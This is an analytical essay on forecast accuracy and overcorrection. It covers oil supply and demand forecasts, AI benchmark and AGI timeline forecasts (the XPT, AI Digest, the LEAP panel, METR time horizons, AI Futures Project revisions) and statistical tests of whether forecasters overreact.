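How much forecasters should correct depends on whether their errors had a pattern. Michael Lynch, a critic of Hubbert whom Deming quotes, argued that persistent errors in one direction prove that a theory or its parameters need revision. Estimates of total recoverable oil had risen for 50 years, so forecasters in 1998 should have expected them to keep rising. They should have predicted a later peak and given a much wider range of dates. This large correction would still have left some chance of an early peak.

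### From peak supply to peak demand

Forecasters now argue mostly about when demand will peak, as electric vehicles and other technologies replace oil. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which rich countries founded after the 1973 embargo, publishes the best-known scenarios. In 2024, all three of its main scenarios showed demand peaking before 2030. A year later, it revived a scenario in which demand keeps growing until at least 2050, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025).

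| Forecast | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| IEA, Stated Policies (2025) | Peak of 102 in 2030 |
| IEA, Current Policies (2025) | 105 in 2035, 113 in 2050 |
| IEA, Stated Policies (2026) | Just over 101 in 2035 |
| IEA, Additional Response (2026) | 97 in 2035, 85 in 2050 |
| OPEC (2026) | 113.3 in 2030, 124.1 in 2050 |

Critics of the earlier forecasts welcomed the revival of the Current Policies scenario, which looked like a reversal. The think tank NCEA (2026) praised the return of "much-needed realism". But Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains that Current Policies counts only measures already in force or in law, while Stated Policies adds firmly developed plans, so a swing can be measured only by comparing the same scenario in successive years. In Stated Policies, the peak moved only from shortly before 2030 to about 2030, according to Gas Outlook, although NCEA notes that it was also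 higher.

There were good reasons for a revision of that size. S&P Global (2025) lists weaker American climate policy and slower adoption of electric vehicles among the causes. Politics may have affected the presentation more than the numbers. Inspectioneering (2025) reports that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had called the agency's peak forecasts "nonsensical", and that the United States is the agency's largest funder. Carbon Brief's *IEA* notes that the agency put the no-peak scenario first in its 2025 report. It could have done so in response to pressure, without its analysts changing their views.

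The 2026 war with Iran tested whether the IEA would overreact to a shock. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused the largest disruption to oil supplies in modern history, yet Evans found that the agency's main scenarios had barely changed. The IEA speculated in a separate case that governments might respond by moving away from oil faster. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* gives the figures for that case.

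OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, forecasts no peak in oil demand. MarineLink's *OPEC Maintains Robust Oil Growth Forecast Over Next Four Years* (2026) reports that OPEC has steadily raised its long-term forecasts since the pandemic, and that its members depend heavily on oil income. Part of OPEC's disagreement with the IEA is about current demand. OPEC put demand at 105.1 million barrels a day in 2025, while the IEA's figure for 2024 was about 100 million, a gap too large for one year's growth to explain.

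There is little evidence so far that official forecasts of peak demand have overcorrected. The prediction of a peak by 2030 hasn't failed yet, and because scenarios don't come with probabilities, it will be hard to say how large a correction a failure would justify. Shorter-term forecasts will be easier to grade. In August 2026 the IEA expected demand to fall by 1.6 million barrels a day that year, according to Gulf News' *Global oil demand expected to decline by 1.6 mb/d in 2026*. In October OPEC still expected it to rise by 0.2 million, according to Xinhua's *Global oil demand to see slower growth in 2026* (2026).

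## How far off recent AI forecasts have been

Most recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low. Superforecasters were the furthest off, but even people who expected AGI within a few years have been surprised. Some forecasts have been too optimistic, particularly company leaders' deadlines and programmers' estimates of how much time AI would save them.

### The 2022 tournament

The most thoroughly documented errors come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI or pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses these two numbers, but this must be a slip, because 88 superforecasters answered one of the questions. Participants forecast and debated in four stages. The organisers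 rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three of them were about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems: MATH (competition problems for secondary school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

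The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the results AI achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and on every question the superforecasters gave the actual result less than half the probability that the experts did. Participants made their last forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out, so they had much less evidence than anyone forecasting AI today.

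Other forecasters made the same mistake at about the same time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor. In the first, which began in 2021, professional forecasters greatly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Their forecasts were too low again in the second, which covered 2023, and AI experts' forecasts were even lower.

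Over all 38 questions, the XPT superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Part of the explanation is that both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, unlike in AI, where they underestimated it, and the experts' climate forecasts were further off. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

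On these questions, superforecasters expected less technological change than experts did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI, where change was fast, and more accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. A general habit of expecting little change would produce this pattern even if superforecasters were not reacting to failed AI predictions. That habit is often a good one. Individual participants in the XPT did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that assumed current trends would continue. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend formula.

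### People who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later analysed all 421 participants' forecasts. Most participants had come through X or the publication's newsletter, and the group was unusually confident about AI. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Past disappointments did not lower these people's forecasts very far, if they lowered them at all.

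| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
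| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good. Two were almost exactly right, one was somewhat too high, and the OSWorld forecast was about 13 points too low, although the benchmark's designers changed most of its tasks during the year. Only the Cybench forecast was clearly wrong. Judging by the reasons some respondents gave, many had not extrapolated the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

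Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On average, 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained it, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

Part of the revenue error came from the starting value, which relied on figures for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of only about $19 billion, far too low. The forecasters most inclined to believe in rapid progress underestimated AI revenue and overestimated public concern about AI.

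Epoch AI also counts one of the survey's forecasts about dangerous abilities as an underestimate. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone do serious harm, and respondents gave a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. The rating did rise, but one outcome is only weak evidence against a 30% forecast. Respondents gave 60% and 65% chances that two other ratings would rise, and both did.

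Forecasts of FrontierMath scores changed quickly after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. The model scored about 24% on the test, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median from after it was about 10% above. The later forecasters were closer, though Epoch AI thinks they gave o3 slightly too much weight.

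### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median AGI dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

These dates depend on two conditions that are easy to leave out when quoting them. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks in that job, at no more than five times the human cost. It asked experts to estimate the date on the assumption that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance. Multiplying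 the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and by the same calculation the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

Nobody can grade those forecasts yet, but the panel also made some that can be checked much sooner. These are about the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff estimate how long a human expert takes to do each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fit a curve to find how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has an 80% horizon of two hours, the curve predicts an 80% chance of success on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself usually finishes faster.

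When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's forecast and was within 15% of the other two.

Those two forecasts are almost certainly too low as well. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test the next model, Mythos 5. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR did not give a time horizon for Mythos 5 because the tasks were too easy to show the limit of what it could do. But METR considered the improvement roughly in line with the existing trend.

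The panel's error seems to have come from using a growth rate that was too slow. Its forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling every 216 days. That is close to the long-run rate of about 210 days that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). But he also found that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025. At that faster rate, the experts would have forecast about 5.6 hours. The same rate, starting from Mythos Preview's result in May, gives about 10 hours by the end of the year.

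The panel's longer-range forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. Experts gave an even chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. That is little more than one doubling from the level they expected at the end of 2026, so their two medians imply a doubling time of around three years, about five times as long as the long-run figure. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown, and the public said 2037. If the 2025 rate had continued after May, AI would have reached eight hours in November 2026.

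People who follow AI closely make this kind of error too. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, but she forecast more in case progress had sped up. A model released in February then reached about 12 hours, up from five. By March she expected more than 100 hours, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

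Her forecast may never be scored precisely. The uncertainty range for the February model was 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), LessWrong user ErnestScribbler found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Forecasts of the trend are therefore easier to test than forecasts of a particular number of hours.

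The doublings also differ in difficulty. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so the unevenness does little to excuse the panel's forecasts.

The panel has meanwhile raised its expectations. In mid-2025 and again in the eighth wave, participants rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, for superforecasters.

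### Forecasts that were too high

Company leaders have often been too optimistic about dates. In 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Its robotaxis first carried paying passengers in June 2025, in one part of Austin, with an employee in the front seat of each car. In 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, but no system had reached that level by then.

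A prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is harder to grade. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve, but he didn't make clear whose code he meant. Anthropic said in a securities filing, which Infobae reported in October 2026, that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions that September. This was a year after Amodei's first deadline, but the figure doesn't show when the share first passed 90%, so he may have been nearly right about his own company. The prediction failed for programming in general. Google, which also develops AI and uses it heavily, said in October 2025 that AI was generating almost half of its code.

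Executives have an interest in exciting customers and investors, so their deadlines are a poor guide to what informed people believed. But some independent forecasters also overestimated progress in 2025. Greenblatt had found arguments for very fast progress that year fairly compelling, and such progress could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about two hours and 17 minutes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had been slower than in their scenario of rapid AI development.

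In November, nine months after its forecasts had looked too optimistic, the same group was surprised to find that they now looked too cautious. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this very unexpected and calculated that it put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate is uncertain. Its staff would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Anthropic had METR remove much of the evidence from the published report.

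The clearest overestimate of AI's usefulness comes from an experiment METR ran in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and the economists and machine learning experts METR consulted expected nearly 40%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers still believed afterwards that it had saved them time.

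That result applied to the tools of early 2025 and to people who already knew their projects well. METR began a larger follow-up later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first study now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Both were probably too low, because many programmers now found AI so useful that they refused to take part if they might have to work without it, and others held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

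METR has since tried comparing AI models with one another instead of with unaided work. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a model from earlier that year. The pilot was small and used a single task, and it can't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI.

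People can also draw overly optimistic conclusions from accurate forecasts of benchmark scores. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared a projection of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. The projection gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on other benchmarks, not from a METR measurement, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

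METR's update of November 2026 included messier tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in its title that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

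### Many forecasts, few independent outcomes

| Forecasters | When | Subject | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Three benchmarks and Olympiad gold | Far too low |
| XPT domain experts | 2022 | The same | Too low |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | Five benchmarks | Small on most, too low on Cybench |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | AI companies' revenue | Too low by almost half |
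| AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | Public concern | Too high by a factor of three |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Task length at the end of 2026 | Almost certainly too low |
| Programmers in METR's trial | Early 2025 | Time saved by AI | Too high |
| Musk and Amodei | 2019–2025 | Dates for products and abilities | Mostly too early |

Many of these outcomes had the same causes, so counting the rows overstates the evidence that forecasters have a general bias against AI progress. A better model usually scores higher in mathematics, programming and reading together, so someone who underestimates it will be wrong on several questions at once. Epoch AI found that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics,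 where companies can check answers automatically and have focused their training.

How strongly the XPT results favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' depends on how closely the four AI outcomes were linked. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of getting all four would be the product of their separate probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. By Bayes' rule, the results would then favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. If the outcomes were so closely linked that the least likely one, Olympiad gold, almost guaranteed the rest, the probability of all four would be about the same as that of Olympiad gold alone, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The results would then favour the experts' view by less than 4 to 1.

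Statisticians can express the same problem as an effective number of outcomes. If every pair of errors among $n$ forecasts has the same correlation $\rho$, the average error is as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, which is only an illustration, four benchmarks count as about 1.2 independent outcomes and a hundred benchmarks would still count as fewer than 1.3. More people answering the same questions wouldn't help much either, since they would all be right or wrong about the same few models.

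Results from different years and subjects are more informative. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores in Steinhardt's contests and the XPT, and the LEAP panel probably underestimated task length in 2026, after everyone had seen several years of rapid progress. This makes it unlikely that the XPT forecasters were just unlucky with one or two models. But in between, the AI Digest respondents forecast most benchmarks well. They were more optimistic about AI and were forecasting only one year ahead instead of nearly three, so it's unclear which of these made the difference.

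The evidence indicates that superforecasters in 2022, and to a lesser extent AI experts, expected too little progress on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that both groups probably did so again in 2026. It doesn't establish that their AGI forecasts are too low, because AGI also requires the kinds of judgement that METR found lacking. Some of the XPT's remaining questions will test this more directly when they come due in 2030. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists.

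## Testing forecast revisions for overcorrection

Nobody can yet grade a forecast of AGI by 2040, and people disagree about what such a forecast should have been. But researchers can test whether forecasters tend to react too strongly, because a good forecaster's mistakes are unpredictable. If she knew that she usually revised her forecasts too much, she would revise them less. Economists have turned this idea into tests of a forecaster's errors, her reversals and the total movement of her forecasts.

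These tests detect overreaction to any kind of news, so a researcher looking for overcorrection has to apply them to revisions people made because an earlier prediction failed.

### Errors after a revision

The error test checks whether a forecaster's revisions predict her remaining errors. It fits a line through many past forecasts:

$$\text{outcome} - \text{new forecast} = a + b \times \text{revision} + \text{noise}$$

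For a yes-or-no question, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The constant $a$ measures any general tendency to forecast too low or too high. The slope $b$ should be zero. A negative slope means the forecaster overreacts, since outcomes tend to fall back towards her old forecast. With a slope of −0.3 and no general bias, raising a forecast by 10 points would leave it 3 points too high on average. A positive slope means she doesn't revise her forecasts enough.

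The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected American economic forecasts every quarter since 1968, is a good source of data for this test. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) applied the test to average forecasts and found a positive slope, meaning that the average moved too little. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found the same for average forecasts of inflation a year ahead, but when they tested individual forecasters, the slope was clearly negative, meaning that individuals revised too much. Bordalo and colleagues (2020) independently reached the same conclusion about individuals. Broer and Kohlhas also found their pattern in forecasts of other economic variables, in the euro area, and among people who don't call themselves professional forecasters.

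An average forecast can move too little even when every forecaster overreacts. Suppose several forecasters all expect 2% inflation, and each then sees a different clue about the true figure. Each clue is only as reliable as the old forecast, so each person should move halfway towards her own clue. Inflation is heading for 4%, and the clues average 4% because their errors cancel out. If everyone overreacts and moves 70% of the way, the average forecast rises to 3.4%, which is still too low. Someone who could see all the clues would forecast 4%. Over many such rounds, regressing forecast errors on revisions would give a slope of about −0.3 for individuals and +0.4 for the average. So a slow-moving survey median doesn't prove that its respondents are cautious about changing their minds.

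Broer and Kohlhas found that individual forecasters overreacted to some public information and underreacted to other information. They favour the explanation that forecasters are overconfident in their own information and underrate other people's. A forecaster might also exaggerate on purpose to get noticed. Carelessness could produce a negative slope too. If someone enters 5% instead of 3%, the error makes the revision too large and the outcome look too low. But Broer and Kohlhas argue that neither exaggeration nor carelessness explains the underreaction to some public news.

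The error test needs many forecasts with known outcomes. It can be used on AI benchmarks, but not yet on AGI.

### Revisions that reverse

The reversal test compares each revision with the next one, so researchers can use it without knowing the outcome. If upward revisions are usually followed by downward ones, the forecaster is probably overreacting. If she keeps revising in the same direction, she is probably reacting too slowly. The test requires at least three dated answers from the same person to the same question, and preferably many more.

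Suppose that in four yearly surveys a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 30%, 15%, 35% and then 20%. The second revision more than reverses the first, and the third reverses most of the second, as we would expect if the forecaster were overreacting.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, point out two weaknesses of this test. The tester must choose how long to allow for a reversal, and the result can depend on that choice. The test also ignores the size of the revisions, so a forecast that reverses by one point can look as bad as one that reverses by twenty. They think the test works well when people overreact and correct themselves in the next period, but less well for several more common biases.

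### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's test compares how much a forecast moves with how much more certain the forecaster becomes. They measure uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the probability $p$ is 50% and zero when the forecaster is sure either way. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in $p$. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, as in a rational market, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

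The reason is easiest to see for a single step. If a forecast goes from $p$ to $p'$, then

$$(p'-p)^2 - [p(1-p)-p'(1-p')] = (2p-1)(p-p')$$

A Bayesian's next forecast should on average equal her current one, which already accounts for any change she could foresee. Therefore $p-p'$ averages zero, and so does the whole right-hand side. The same is true of every later step.

For the forecaster who went from 30% to 15%, 35% and 20%, the calculation is:

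- Movement: $0.15^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.085$
- Fall in uncertainty: $0.30 \times 0.70 - 0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.05$

She moved 70% more than her gain in certainty, whereas a rational person's movement equals the gain on average. But this proves little, because rational people often have paths like hers. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of an observer who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. The estimate starts at 25%. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 50%, and the second coin then takes it to 0% or 100%. The total movement is 0.3125, although uncertainty has fallen by only 0.1875. So half the time, a rational observer moves 67% more than the fall in uncertainty. When the first coin lands tails, the observer moves much less, so movement across the two cases equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

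A single path shows irrationality only if its movement is unusually large. For a forecaster who starts at 50% and follows a question until it is settled, Augenblick and Rabin's limit for 95% confidence is a movement of 2.69, or about eleven swings of 50 points each. They think the true limit is lower, perhaps 1.31, which would still take more than five such swings. With many paths, a researcher can test the average movement instead. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take 36 paths like the one above.

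Between 2011 and 2014, more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and on average their forecasts moved 20% too much. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. Overreaction could explain the excess movement, but so could forecasters neglecting what they knew before the latest news. Large random errors in the recorded forecasts would also raise the 20% figure.

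The movement test doesn't work on a series of AGI dates. The test relies on probabilities lying between 0 and 1, which limits how far a rational person's forecasts should swing, and expected dates have no such bounds. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from a rational forecaster.

Dates also move later because time passes. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, and that chance puts her median five years away. After a year without AGI or any other news, her median should still be five years away, so the date she gives should be a year later than before. To avoid both problems, a researcher should ask the same people each time for the probability of AGI by a fixed date.

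### AI timelines from 2023 to 2026

Many well-known forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) that the expected date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus went from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. By July 2026 his own timelines had shortened by about a year since January, which he thought was typical of people who followed the subject closely.

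Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have kept unusually full records of their AGI forecasts. Both work at the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median dates below come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

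| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 (August) | 2033 (July) |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

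Since then, the group has mostly described changes to its forecasts using milestones that come before AGI. One is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

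The largest change came on 10 November, mainly because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

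These records can suggest overreaction or underreaction, depending on how often one checks the forecasts. From year to year, Lifland moved his forecast earlier in 2024, later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which looks like overreaction. But within those years he moved it earlier three times in a row and then later twice in a row. Kokotajlo moved his later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026. By the reversal test, these runs suggest that both men updated too slowly. Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later during 2025, and the passage of time might explain one year of that shift.

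The movement test needs probabilities, so applying it to Kokotajlo takes some guesswork. A median of 2027 implies that he thought AGI had just over a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, say 55%. By January 2026, when his median was December 2030, the chance might have been 20%. He has usually been the most bullish of the group, so in November he may have been at the top of its range, 65%. These numbers give a movement of about 0.33 and a fall in uncertainty of only 0.02.

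A rational forecaster could easily show an excess that large. Someone who starts at 55% should average about 0.25 of total movement by the time the question is settled, and many will have more. Uncertainty can also rise for good reasons. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that a year of new data should make the group more certain on average, "but also it could easily go up". A rise in uncertainty is particularly likely when AGI starts to look further away, because the forecast then spreads over more years.

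### Why forecasters moved later in 2025

If a failed prediction caused the 2025 revisions, the most obvious candidate is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes the model as exactly on the existing trend but "a massive flop" in the public imagination. A single disappointing launch is weak evidence, the kind that people overreacted to in the card experiments.

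The dates don't support GPT-5 as the main cause, at least for these forecasters. Lifland had already moved from 2031 to 2033 in July, and Kokotajlo had begun moving in February. Kokotajlo did make his largest revision in August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had just written that AGI before 2029 now seemed substantially less likely. But Greenblatt explained in a reply on Redwood's blog that most of his update had not come from GPT-5. The release had prompted him to write up what he had learned that year.

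OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, were trained to work through problems at length and were much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. Many people hoped that these gains would carry over to messier tasks. Wiblin writes that by the second half of 2025 they mostly hadn't, and the models still couldn't be relied on to book a flight or organise an event. People who had been counting on the gains to carry over therefore had a good reason to expect AGI later than they had before.

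AI progress hadn't slowed when people moved their forecasts later. Wiblin cites Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks, on which progress had been two to three times faster since September 2024. Other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration, but he found none in which progress in late 2025 was slower than before. People revised their forecasts because they had expected even faster progress. The early enthusiasm about reasoning models may therefore have been the overreaction, and some of the later pessimism may have been a sensible correction.

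Much of the change in the AI Futures Project's forecasts came from correcting faults in its own model. Lifland's reasons for his July revision included corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced programmers down. His November revision followed early results from a new model. According to Wiblin, the old model had ignored that AI research gets harder as researchers use up the easier discoveries, and including this pushed the group's timelines back by one to two years. This correction would have been justified even if GPT-5 had been a great success.

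In practice, the two causes are hard to separate. In February 2025 Kokotajlo said that an argument developed by Lifland and another colleague had convinced him to move his forecast from 2027 to 2028. He added that he probably found it convincing because events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training a model, had already shaped his intuitions. If disappointment makes people look harder for errors that made a forecast too early, a failed expectation can cause a revision even when the stated reason is technical and correct.

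Some of the evidence that persuaded people in 2025 later turned out to be weaker than it looked. In January 2026 Wiblin reported that more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think, which he expected to become too expensive to continue. By July he had largely withdrawn the argument, because Redwood Research had found that the cost of AI stayed at around 3% of the cost of human labour as tasks got longer. People who had moved their forecasts later because of the original argument weren't necessarily overcorrecting, since they may have reacted properly to evidence that was wrong.

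### Early results for the error test

The outcomes so far seem at first to show that the 2025 revisions were an overreaction, because people moved their timelines later and AI then progressed faster than they expected. In August 2026, even the fastest of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report three months later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it.

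But Benjamin Todd's own forecasts were among them, and he made his in March 2025, before most people moved their dates later. His error therefore can't have been an overcorrection to that summer's disappointments. If forecasters were too cautious both before and after the revisions, the cause is probably a general bias, which would appear in the error test's constant $a$ and not in its slope. The slope would be negative only if moving dates later tended to leave people further below the outcome than usual. A researcher could check whether the people who moved their dates furthest in 2025 made the largest underestimates in 2026, allowing for how cautious each had been beforehand.

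Forecasters may also have been right to expect slower progress than they had expected a year earlier. In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put actual progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the estimate to 75%. The surprise in November was about how much AI was speeding up research at one company, so it doesn't show that every earlier revision was a mistake.

### Shared news, definitions and selection

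The swings look more significant than they are because almost all the forecasters saw the same models and read the same reports, and several influenced one another directly. Kokotajlo revised his forecast after hearing arguments from Lifland and Greenblatt, and Lifland attributes his mid-2024 revision partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. As with the benchmark results, many revisions may amount to only a few independent tests.

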